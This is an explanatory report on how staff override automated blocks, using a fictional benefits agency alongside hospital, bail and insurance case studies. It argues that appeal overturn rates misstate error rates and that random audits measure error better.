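The payment to Omar Reid was one of about 40 exceptions that the invented agency grants in a month, few enough for a reviewer to read each one. Some real organisations have let an exception become too common for anyone to check every use. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and criminal justice, not from AI decisions, and concerns staff who open restricted files, dismiss warnings about drugs or depart from predictions of reoffending. An agency can use it to help recognise an exception that is going wrong, but not to predict how often staff will override a blocked payment.

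### Norwegian hospital records

Hospitals in Norway have long let staff authorise themselves to open a patient's record if they give a reason. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital system that relied heavily on such exceptions. According to a later summary in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021), staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records this way, and about 45% of the system's users had done so.

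These figures count a record even if staff opened it a hundred times normally and once by exception, so they do not mean that half of all look-ups were exceptions. Still, Rostad and Edsberg concluded that look-ups by exception were too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptional. The log was huge and most of the reasons in it were standard phrases or uninformative, so nobody could feasibly audit it for misuse. The informative reasons pointed to needs that the hospital could have met without an exception.

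Norway's auditor general (Riksrevisjonen) tested four large hospital trusts in 2014 and published the results in *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*. Staff had normal access to the records of patients they were currently treating. They had to authorise themselves if the patient had not yet been admitted, was in another department or had gone home, though none of these situations is an emergency. At Oslo University Hospital, normal access generally ended 14 days after discharge, so a doctor who took a former patient's call on day 15 needed an exception to read the file.

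The trusts also had a separate emergency route, which gave access to records across general medicine, mental health and addiction treatment. Two of the four trusts did not use it. Staff had come to use the self-authorised route routinely, for everyday work that the normal permissions did not cover.

Staff had to choose a reason from a list, which they told the auditors did not suit their work. They could bypass the list, because the software accepted any word or even a single character as a reason. A reviewer reading the log could not tell a doctor preparing for surgery from an employee curious about a neighbour.

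The trusts rarely checked their logs. Oslo reported more than 100 million look-ups a year. At one minute each, checking them all would take more than 1,100 people working the same hours as the invented agency's reviewers. St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim estimated that it did about ten log checks a year, and the University Hospital of North Norway had done 45 in three years. All four trusts said their methods were unsuitable for detecting snooping, and St. Olavs had found its cases through specific suspicions and tips from patients. A master's thesis, *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, also found, by simulation, that a large hospital could not audit every exception and that auditing even a few percent would be a very large job.

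Helse Bergen did better with its emergency route, whose log it reviewed every month. Hospitals can review emergency access if they keep routine access out of the same log. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis, recommends fitting permissions to how care proceeds. In North Norway, for example, a record became available once staff had assessed the referral and decided on treatment, so they needed no exception to prepare for the patient.

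Wider permissions reduce the number of exceptions, but not necessarily the amount of unjustified access. St. Olavs gave many kinds of staff normal access to both general and psychiatric records. These staff did not have to give a reason for their look-ups, so a low exception count there would have been poor evidence of good privacy. Similarly, if an agency let call handlers release £100 whenever they liked, exceptions might almost disappear without any drop in unjustified payments.

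### Warnings about medicines

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, software may warn that the patient is allergic to it, that the dose is too high or that the drug interacts with another. The doctor can usually override the alert by choosing a reason. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such overrides, using data from 2000 to 2017. Doctors and other prescribers overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts. Reviewers judged anything from none to all of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study and the type of alert.

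A high override rate can mean that staff are careless or that the software warns about the wrong things. The two causes can also reinforce each other, since people who see many pointless alerts tend to stop reading them (alert fatigue). One study in the review, by Nanji and colleagues, of outpatient care from 2009 to 2011, shows how little the override rate reveals by itself. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides judged inappropriate.

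| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | All alerts overridden inappropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48% |
| Reduced kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |

Hospital staff overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. The hospital therefore had reason to make the allergy alert more selective, but switching off the kidney alert because staff ignored it would have removed a warning that patients needed.

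The setting also matters. In an intensive care study by Wong and colleagues, staff overrode 97% of kidney alerts, and reviewers judged 88% of those overrides appropriate. The two studies may have used different criteria, and intensive care staff watch their patients much more closely than outpatient staff can. Even so, a manager who compared only the override rates would have investigated the wrong staff.

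Researchers reviewed individual cases to tell whether overrides came from careless staff or bad alerts. Doctors, pharmacists and nurses agreed on criteria for each type of alert, based on published guidelines and their own experience. They then compared the prescriber's stated reason with the patient's chart. "Patient has tolerated this before" was a good reason if the chart showed earlier prescriptions without a reaction. "Will monitor" was another common reason, and a reviewer could check whether monitoring was suitable for that drug. Agreement between reviewers was high, with kappa values from 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The reviewers therefore applied the criteria consistently, though the criteria could still be wrong.

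Five of the 23 studies looked at harm from drugs, and Poly and colleagues list all five as finding more harm after inappropriate overrides. Strict alerts, which staff cannot override, might prevent some of this harm, but the review advises using them sparingly. A strict alert that is wrong can block a patient's treatment.

At the invented agency, a reviewer would have to examine both the block and the exception. If staff keep lifting wrong blocks, the fault is in the software or its data. If they keep lifting correct blocks for reasons that the file contradicts, the fault is in how staff use exceptions. Reviewing only exceptions misses every wrong block that staff left in place, perhaps because of automation bias, so the agency also needs to audit a random sample of the blocks that were not lifted.

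### Medicine cabinets

Many hospital wards keep drugs in computerised cabinets that normally release a drug only after a pharmacist approves the order. A nurse can override this check when a patient cannot wait.

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, was supposed to give a patient the sedative Versed. She could not find it in the drug cabinet, so she used its override and took out vecuronium instead, which paralyses the muscles. The patient, Charlene Murphey, died. Kelman (2022), in *As a nurse faces prison for a deadly error, her colleagues worry*, reported Vaught's account that overrides were an everyday practice at the hospital, where technical problems had been delaying access to drugs. A jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect in March 2022.

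Prosecutors emphasised the warnings Vaught had missed, including one on the vial. She admitted her mistake, but many nurses thought the hospital's system had made it more likely. Both explanations can be true. When staff use overrides for routine supplies, an override is no longer a sign that they are doing something unusual, so they have less reason to stop and check what they are holding. One death cannot show how often this happens. A hospital can reduce the risk by allowing overrides only for drugs that patients may need within minutes, and by fixing the delays that lead nurses to use overrides for anything else.

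### Risk scores in probation and bail

Probation officers and judges often receive a score that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend or miss a court date. They can override the score, and researchers can later compare their decisions with what happened.

Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016), in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, studied US probation officers who could change the risk level that a scoring tool had assigned. The officers changed roughly one in ten levels, almost always upwards, and the changed levels predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. Many of these overrides were for people convicted of sexual offences, and the officers may have been considering how serious a new crime would be instead of how likely it was. The seriousness of a possible crime may justify closer supervision, but recording it as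 a higher probability of reoffending makes the score less accurate.

From 2011, Kentucky law required judges to consider a defendant's risk level when setting bail and favoured releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without a money bond, but judges could override that recommendation. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that the law changed bail decisions at first but only slightly raised the share of defendants released, and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that judges were more likely to override the recommendation of release for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Because the recommendation was the same for both groups, part of the unequal treatment came from the overrides.

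More recent work finds that a few people override well. Bail decisions are hard to study because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have returned to court. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) addressed this problem by comparing judges who received broadly similar cases but released different numbers of defendants. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it would have, and most did no better than picking cases at random. The other 10% improved both accuracy and fairness, and reacted less strongly to striking events.

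The bail study does not show that nine in ten of the agency's call handlers should lose their powers. The judges had to predict what a defendant would do, which no document could have told them, while Priya Nair was dealing with a present need and could check a payroll record. Her exceptions can also only help the person, whereas the probation officers mostly made supervision stricter. The study better supports measuring each person's overrides separately, because an average would have hidden the judges who did well.

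### From 40 exceptions to 800

The agency's 40 monthly exceptions are 1% of its blocks and take 20 hours to review. If the number rose to 800, or 20% of blocks, the reviews would take 400 hours, which is 83% of the 480 hours the four reviewers have for all their work.

If the reviewers start with the exceptions, they have 80 hours left and can decide about 53 of the month's 290 appeals. If they start with the appeals, they have 45 hours left and can review 90 exceptions, leaving 710 unread. The actual shortfall would be larger because each exception also opens an appeal. If even 200 of the 800 exceptions led to appeals that would not otherwise have been made, those appeals would take another 300 hours.

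This can happen even when everyone is honest. If the false payroll match that blocked Reid's claim affected 190 people, each might call every week because the block would still apply to the next payment. Call handlers who granted £100 per call would make 760 exceptions in four weeks, on top of the usual 40. Every exception might be justified, but all 190 people would still be blocked at the end of the month.

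Once reviews fall behind, staff learn that nobody reads their reasons, so they write shorter, vaguer ones. Reviewers then have to find out what happened themselves, which slows each review and makes the backlog grow faster. Callers may also hear that the agency seldom checks. The exception then has the same weaknesses as the Norwegian log, and the agency is also paying out money through it.

Random sampling is the quickest way to find out what is causing the exceptions. Reviewing 60 of the 800 exceptions takes 30 hours. If 45 of the 60 involve the same false match, the agency can estimate that it accounts for 75% of all exceptions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%. It can then investigate the match once instead of reading hundreds of nearly identical files. The other reviews are still needed, but reviewers can do them much faster when they know what most of the cases have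 in common.

Software might help choose which exceptions to examine first. Yeng and colleagues simulated a year of record access at a hospital with 53 employees. They included harmless emergency access and intruders using stolen accounts, then trained programs to tell these apart from normal work. On the test data, the best program found 88% of the working days that involved an intruder, with almost no false alarms. The programs were much worse at separating harmless exceptions from normal work. When one of the better ones flagged a day as unusual, it was wrong about a third of the time.

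The intruders were fairly easy to find because the simulation made them open more records than honest staff and often ignore the usual order of work. An employee who pays a friend £100 once a month would look like everybody else. The agency can use such a program to review suspicious cases first, but should not use it to exempt the others from review.

### Warning signs

*Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) describes review after the event as inefficient because an expert has to examine each suspicious case. The agency therefore needs warning signs that it can count every week, while the numbers are still small enough to act on. One is the total number of exceptions, which managers should investigate when it reaches 60 a month instead of waiting until the reviewers run out of time at 90.

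| Warning sign | Example at the agency | First response |
|---|---|---|
| One issuer far above colleagues | 12 exceptions in a month, when the average is four | A second reviewer reads all 12 without knowing who issued them |
| The same reason again and again | "No heating, payroll match doubtful" in 30 cases | Compare the facts, and report a shared cause to whoever maintains the software |
| Late or missing reviews | Fewer than 95% finished by their deadline | Bring in trained reviewers from other teams; limit new exceptions to smaller sums |
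| Renewals | A third exception for the same person | Decide the person's appeal that day, or have a reviewer set up a standing exception with an end date |
| Unequal use across groups | Staff grant 60% of requests in English and 27% of those through an interpreter | Read the refused requests and test whether the questions work in translation |

One call handler may issue more exceptions than the others because of the shifts they work. If the agency had ten trained handlers and requests reached them at random, there would be less than a 1% chance that any of them would issue 12 of the 40 exceptions. But somebody who works on Friday evenings will hear from more people who cannot wait until Monday, so the agency should compare handlers on the same shifts. It should also look at handlers who never grant an exception, because they may be refusing people who need one.

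This comparison works only if staff use their own accounts. In three of the four Oslo departments that Riksrevisjonen tested, staff said they had borrowed one another's usernames and passwords. If staff at the agency did the same, one person's exceptions would appear under another's name, and an honest handler could face questions about payments that somebody else made.

Thirty overrides with the same recorded reason may reflect 30 people with the same problem, or staff may be pasting in a stock phrase. The reviewer can tell by checking the notes behind them. Thirty different payroll records from distant addresses suggest a fault in the matching. Thirty empty notes suggest that the form accepts anything, and the agency should make the system reject any request that lacks a fact specific to the case.

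Issuers lose their powers when reviews of their exceptions fall behind. This rule makes sense if one handler's cases are late because that handler never answers the reviewer's questions. But if all the reviews are late because there are too few reviewers, the rule would soon suspend every handler and leave people like Reid without help. In that case, the agency should find more reviewers and reduce the amount that each exception can release, so that a mistake costs less while the queue is long.

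When an agency keeps renewing a person's exception, it is using an emergency measure in place of a decision. One exception gives the agency a few days to examine the case. By the third, the person has had to plead for money three times over the same unresolved block. The agency should track how many people receive repeated exceptions as well as how many exceptions it grants, because 40 exceptions spread across 40 people need a different response from 40 spread across ten.

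The log of refused requests lets the agency compare groups. Suppose 60 people ask in English and 36 succeed, while 15 ask through an interpreter and four succeed. A gap that large would be unusual by chance, but 15 cases are too few to show why it exists. The interpreter may be leaving out the detail that matters, or staff may be less willing to believe the caller. The agency should also compare the number of requests with the number of people blocked in each group. If almost nobody in a heavily blocked group asks, equal success rates will hide the fact that people in that group don't know they can ask.

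None of these signs proves misuse, and there is little evidence that rules based on them work. Hospitals commonly flag staff who open the records of relatives or colleagues, but *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (Hedda, Malin and colleagues, 2018) notes that researchers have done little to test whether such rules find inappropriate access. The agency can test its own rules by having reviewers read a random sample of unflagged exceptions alongside the flagged ones. If they find problems equally often in both groups, the warning signs are no better than chance, and the agency should change them.

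## What appeal figures say about error

The share of appealed blocks that reviewers overturn doesn't show how often a system makes mistakes. At the invented agency, reviewers overturn 39% of appealed blocks, but the true error rate is 15%, and a system that makes a third as many mistakes could also have an overturn rate of 39%. The managers don't know the true error rate, so if a journalist asks how often the software wrongly blocks a claim, they may be tempted to give the overturn rate instead, which would mislead the journalist.

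### One overturn rate, two systems

An overturn rate depends on how often the system is wrong, who appeals and how well reviewers decide. Let *E* be the share of blocks that are wrong. Let *a_w* and *a_r* be the shares of wrong and right blocks that people appeal, and let *o_w* and *o_r* be the shares of those appeals in which the reviewer overturns the block. Then:

overturn rate = (*E·a_w·o_w* + (1 − *E*)·*a_r·o_r*) / (*E·a_w* + (1 − *E*)·*a_r*)

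The numerator is the share of all blocks that are reversed, and the denominator is the share that are appealed. The share of errors that appeals correct is *a_w·o_w*, because a wrong block is corrected only if someone appeals it and a reviewer overturns it.

Each month the agency blocks 600 claimants wrongly and 3,400 correctly. About 120 (20%) of the wrongly blocked claimants appeal, as do 170 (5%) of the correctly blocked ones. Reviewers overturn 96 (80%) of the wrong blocks they see and mistakenly overturn 17 (10%) of the correct ones. They therefore overturn blocks in 113 of the 290 appeals, or 39%, but correct only 16% of the agency's 600 wrong blocks.

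Now suppose that better software blocks just as many claims, but only 5% of them wrongly, and that 67% of the wrongly blocked claimants appeal because the letters are clearer.

| Each month | Error rate 15% | Error rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong blocks | 600 | 200 |
| Appeals against wrong blocks | 120 | 134 |
| Appeals against right blocks | 170 | 190 |
| Reversals | 113 | 126 |
| Overturn rate | 39% | 39% |
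| Share of errors corrected | 16% | 54% |
| People still wrongly blocked | 504 | 93 |

The overturn rate can also change when the software stays the same. If letter-writing tools doubled the appeal rate among rightly blocked claimants to 10%, there would be 460 appeals and 130 reversals, and the overturn rate would fall to 28%. If reviewers instead became more timid and granted half as many appeals from both rightly and wrongly blocked claimants, it would fall to about 19%. In both cases the agency could announce that its decisions had improved. In the second case, 552 people would remain wrongly blocked instead of 504.

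Although a high overturn rate doesn't show how many people gave up, it is still a good reason to investigate, because it means many of those who appealed had to fight for something they should already have had.

### Medicare Advantage in 2024

Some of the fullest appeal figures come from Medicare Advantage, whose insurers must tell CMS how many treatment requests they refuse and what happens on appeal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

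Multiplying the last two figures shows that insurers reversed about 9.3% of all denials, or roughly 380,000. Neither this percentage nor the overturn rate of about four in five measures how many of all denials were wrong, because nobody appealed about 3.6 million of them.

Even if every reversal corrected a mistake and every denial that insurers upheld was right, the error rate could be anywhere from 9% to 98%. It would be 9% if all the unappealed denials were right and 98% if they were all wrong.

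Even the lower figure may overstate error. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. An insurer that refuses such a request, then approves it when the documents arrive, may have been right both times, though the patient still had to wait.

Appeal and success rates also vary greatly between insurers. Kaiser's members appealed 1.6% of its denials, while CVS's members appealed 19.9%. Appeals succeeded 51% of the time at Kaiser and 95.5% of the time at Centene.

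Denial rates are hard to compare too. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance 4.2%, but Elevance received three times as many requests per member, so both issued about 13 denials for every 100 members.

### An audit of denials

A random audit measures error much better than appeal figures do, and Medicare Advantage has had one. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), by the US health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, examined denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Its random sample included 247 eligible refusals of treatment requests.

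Experts in medical billing checked each denial against the coverage rules. When the answer depended on medical need, a doctor read the patient's records, and a denied treatment counted as necessary only if a panel of three doctors agreed. An estimated 13.3% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's rules (95% confidence interval: 8.9% to 19.3%).

Insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed denials over all of 2019, according to KFF. The overturn rate can therefore be above 80% even when the error rate is about 13%. The two figures cover different periods and sets of insurers, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. People appealed only 7.5% of denials that year and probably chose stronger cases than average. Insurers may also have reversed some denials that were correct based on the original documents.

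In the audit, an estimated 2.8% of denials were wrong and were reversed within three months. That is 343 of 1,631 wrong denials, or about 21%, though this is a rough estimate because it rests on few cases. Most of these reversals followed an appeal, and insurers reversed every wrong denial in the sample that somebody appealed. So *o_w* was 100% in the sample, and errors went uncorrected mainly because *a_w* was low.

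One of the patients was an 81-year-old woman with cancer of the womb lining, whose insurer refused a scan meant to show whether the disease had spread. Her doctor appealed and sent more information, and the insurer approved the scan five weeks after the original request. Another insurer refused a chest scan for a 64-year-old with a pacemaker, chest pain and shortness of breath, because the patient had not had an X-ray first. The panel thought the scan was necessary to rule out a life-threatening aneurysm. The insurer had not reversed this denial when the inspector general asked for the file, so in the appeal statistics it looked like a correct refusal that the patient had accepted.

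Not everyone would count all of these denials as errors. Insurers could add their own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray first, and CMS's guidance was too vague for the inspector general to tell which criteria CMS would allow. Since 2024, a rule has barred insurers from being more restrictive than traditional Medicare, the version the government runs itself. The 2019 error rate may not hold today, since both the rules and the insurers' methods have changed.

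### Insurers that concede almost every appeal

The inspector general has since studied requests to move patients from a hospital to a skilled nursing facility, where they receive nursing and therapy while they recover. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) uses data from June 2024. The 19 companies it covers insured 29.3 million people, about 86% of everyone in Medicare Advantage, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for professionals in this kind of care.

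Insurers denied 12% of the requests, patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers overturned 95% of the appealed denials. naviHealth, a contractor that UnitedHealth owns, processed half of the requests and denied 14% of those. Insurers overturned 97% of its appealed denials. UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its own appealed denials, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, from the trade publication Becker's.

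The inspector general concluded that some patients had been refused care they needed, and was concerned about the denials that nobody appealed. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests another possible reason for the high overturn rate. If an insurer upholds a denial and the automatic outside review then overturns it, that counts against the plan's public star rating. If few people appeal, granting every appeal may be cheaper than defending each denial.

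That would make the overturn rate a poor guide to how many of the denials were wrong, but it would hardly excuse the insurer, which would keep the money it saved on everyone who did not appeal. It also can't be the whole explanation, because the same outside review applies to denials of long-term hospital care and inpatient rehabilitation, and insurers upheld most of those. Insurers may defend these denials more often because the care costs more.

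| Care requested | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned | Denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| All services in 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. For every 100 requests of each type, insurers reversed about eight denials of long-term hospital care but only two of nursing care. Insurers deny long-term hospital care so often that even a modest overturn rate affects more of the people who ask for it. A regulator that ranked these services by overturn rate would still investigate nursing facilities first, because their rate is the highest.

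### The separate figures for 2025

Insurers have also begun to publish appeal results on their websites under the 2024 CMS rule. KFF collected the largest insurers' 2025 figures and found that these insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage. The figure was 47% in managed-care plans under Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and 43% on the federal marketplace.

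In Medicare Advantage, the 2025 figure of 67% covers only six large insurers and their standard, non-urgent requests. CMS's current guidance also tells insurers to combine all levels of appeal, including outside reviews. The fall from 80.7% therefore does not mean that appeals became harder to win.

The two figures also use different averages. Insurers had to publish percentages but not the number of appeals, so KFF weighted each result by how many people the plan covered. Suppose two insurers have the same number of members, but one grants 90% of 1,000 appeals and the other grants 40% of 100. The average is 65% when weighted by membership and 85% when weighted by appeals. CMS has proposed a rule that would make insurers publish the counts.

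Neither set of figures separates human decisions from automated ones. A denial may come from a doctor, a fixed rule in the insurer's software, or a recommendation that an employee approved. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. Without that information, nobody can use the 80.7% to work out how often software is wrong, or whether it does better than staff.

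### Medicare's WISeR model

Software has a more explicit role in the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which CMS launched in six states in January 2026. Doctors there must request approval for certain treatments under traditional Medicare, which had rarely required it. Private companies use AI to help assess the requests, and a human clinician must review every denial.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS for records of the programme. EFF reports that two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved. It does not report how many of these denials doctors or patients appealed, or how those appeals were decided.

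In a June 2026 letter from Rep. DelBene's office (2026), members of Congress asked CMS for the appeal rate in each state. They complained that CMS had not yet released comprehensive data, according to *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*, from Becker's.

Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first, and 84% after review by a doctor. If doctors reviewed every request that was not approved at first, they approved about 58% of them (22 of every 38). Such a review reaches people who would never have appealed. The 58% is still not an error rate, because the doctors may have had documents that were missing at the start.

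The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves when it does not pay for a treatment, but they lose their payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). This discourages wrong denials only if people appeal them. If appeals reversed 9.3% of denials, as in Medicare Advantage, a company could still earn money on the other 90.7%, including any that were wrong. Poor quality scores reduce a company's payments by only 5% to 10%, according to EFF.

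Use of the treatments has fallen since WISeR began. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study that compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Steroid injections into the spine fell by 15.0%, and the other treatments by 19.5%. Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they could not yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". Some doctors may have stopped asking for approval. Appeal figures would not include these doctors' patients, because without a request there is no denial to appeal.

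### Complaints to platforms in the EU

Online platforms handle many more appeals than health insurers do. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users challenged 165 million decisions about their content or accounts through the platforms' own complaint systems, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. The announcement does not include the total number of decisions, so it gives no appeal rate. Like the insurers' figures, these mix decisions by software with decisions by staff.

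The largest platforms now report complaints using a common template. In a personal blog post, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the official reports for July to December 2025. Platforms that disclosed outcomes had decided 45.3 million complaints and wholly or partly reversed the original decision in 39.1% of them.

| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not disclosed |
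| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the law offers to an error rate that platforms calculate for themselves, but it is still not very close to one. YouTube's low rate could mean that it moderates accurately, that its reviewers seldom admit a mistake or that it receives many weak complaints. SHEIN's high rate could mean that it removes products carelessly or that sellers often get a product back by supplying a missing document. The platforms also define complaints differently, so even the counts are not strictly comparable.

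The reports also count people whom platforms have barred from complaining. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform must warn users who frequently submit manifestly unfounded complaints and, if they continue, stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period. Platforms reported 1.65 million such suspensions in the half-year. YouTube made 1.52 million of them, about one for every five complaints it decided.

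If YouTube judged these users correctly, their unfounded complaints may help explain its low reversal rate. But YouTube decides which complaints are unfounded. If it suspends someone by mistake, that person can't complain to YouTube about the next wrong decision, so that decision won't appear in its appeal figures.

Few users take a dispute to an outside body. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the same six months. The outside bodies decided 7,770, and 85.5% went against the platform. In the first half of 2025, the figure for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok was 52% of closed cases, according to the European Commission. The later figure may largely reflect default decisions, like those of Appeals Centre Europe, so the increase probably does not mean that platforms became much less accurate.

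### Who appeals, and why most people do not

Prior authorisation offers some evidence that people appeal more often when the refused care is expensive. KFF gives average Medicare payments of $43,000 for a stay in a long-term care hospital, $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $16,000 for a skilled nursing facility. The appeal rates follow the same order, at 36%, 31% and 18%. These patients are usually in hospital when the insurer refuses, so they have staff around them who know how to appeal and need to arrange their next place of care.

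For something cheap, an appeal may not be worth the effort even if it would probably succeed. The inspector general's audit includes a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome whose insurer refused a $112 walking frame because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. The doctors on the panel thought the patient could not walk safely with only a cane. With an 80% chance of success, an appeal would be worth about $90 on average, before counting the time spent on forms and phone calls. Patients who can afford the frame might buy it instead of appealing, while others might go without and risk a fall.

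People do not necessarily appeal the decisions that are most likely to be wrong. In 2022, traditional Medicare required advance approval for only a few services. According to KFF, patients and providers appealed 19.6% of refusals for repeated, scheduled ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. They appealed only 1.5% of refusals for medical equipment but won 63.9% of those appeals. An ambulance company may lose a long series of trips because of one refusal, which would give it a reason to appeal even a weak case.

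Professional help may also lead appeals to correct more errors. The inspector general's audit separately examined refusals to pay for treatment that doctors and hospitals had already provided. An estimated 18.1% of these refusals were wrong, and insurers reversed about 35% of the wrong ones within three months, compared with 21% of wrongly refused treatment requests. Hospitals have billing departments that routinely dispute payment refusals. But both estimates are imprecise, so the difference may be due to chance.

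Other people don't appeal because they find the process too difficult. In earlier KFF research, a quarter of insured adults reported trouble understanding the terms their insurer used. A person who does not understand why the insurer refused a scan will find it hard to say what was wrong with the refusal, and may reasonably assume that the insurer knows its own rules. A sick patient may also have no energy for a dispute.

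The same problem affects account bans by AI companies and mismatches in E-Verify, the US government's system for checking whether someone is allowed to work. A wrongly banned user may open an account with another company instead of appealing, and a wrongly flagged worker may look for another job. A small number of successful appeals could therefore mean that the system is accurate or that people find it easier to go elsewhere.

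The invented agency can find out more by phoning a random sample of the claimants who did not appeal. It should ask whether they received the letter, whether they thought the block was wrong and what stopped them from challenging it. If most never understood the letter, the agency should rewrite it. If most say they expected to lose, the agency could include the overturn rate in the letter. That might also attract weaker appeals, so the agency should test the new letter on some claimants first.

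### Wrongful approvals

Appeals reveal almost nothing about mistakes in a person's favour. The agency lets 46,000 claims through each month, and if 1% of them should have failed, it makes 460 wrong payments. The people who receive the money have no reason to appeal, and many will not know there was a mistake.

WISeR's early appeal figures would similarly miss any mistaken approvals. According to EFF, Innovaccer, which assesses requests in Ohio, told CMS before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. Some of those requests may have been for treatment the patient did not need, but nobody would appeal the approvals because the doctors and patients had what they asked for.

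An agency that corrects its software only in response to appeals will therefore learn about claims it wrongly blocked but not those it wrongly paid, and the appeals will only give it reasons to block fewer claims. Sometimes a third party can challenge a wrong approval, as when someone who reported a threatening post contests a platform's decision to leave it online. But a wrongly paid benefit claim rarely has an obvious victim who knows about it.

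The agency should audit approvals as well as blocks, but it will need a larger sample to measure a rare error precisely. If it checked 200 approvals and found two wrong payments, it would estimate an error rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1% to 3.6%, or about 50 to more than 1,600 wrong payments a month. To estimate a 1% error rate to within half a percentage point, it would have to check about 1,500 approvals.

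### A random audit of 200 blocks

The agency can learn more from a small audit of its blocks, because they are wrong much more often. Suppose trained reviewers audit a random 200 of the month's 4,000 blocks and find that 30 of them, or 15%, were wrong. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* cases, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.15 and *n* = 200, the margin of error is 0.049, or about five percentage points. The agency can tell the journalist that probably between 10% and 20% of its blocks are wrong. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases.

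If each case takes an hour and a half, as an appeal does, the audit takes 300 hours. The agency's four reviewers have 25 hours a month left after appeals and exceptions, enough to audit 16 blocks a month, so they would need about a year. The agency could instead borrow the equivalent of two and a half trained reviewers for a month. That would cost more up front, but a year-long audit might cover several versions of the software and produce an average that isn't accurate for any of them.

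Auditors should check important facts with the claimant or the employer, because rereading the file would not have exposed the false payroll figure in Leah Marsh's case. The HHS Office of Inspector General had to rely on the records insurers supplied and could not tell whether anything was missing. If the agency can't find a file, it should report that case separately, since replacing it with an easier one could hide the decisions that went wrong.

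The margin of five points also leaves out the auditors' own mistakes. Suppose they are no better than the agency's appeal reviewers, who recognise 80% of wrong blocks and mistakenly reject 10% of right ones. With a true error rate of 15%, the audit would on average find that 20.5% of blocks were wrong (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.10). If the agency knows how often its auditors make each mistake, it can correct for this:

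true error rate = (audit result − *o_r*) / (*o_w* − *o_r*)

Here that gives (0.205 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 15%. The agency can estimate the two rates with seeded test cases, though errors in those estimates will widen the margin. It can also reduce the mistakes by having several people agree on difficult cases, as the inspector general's panel did.

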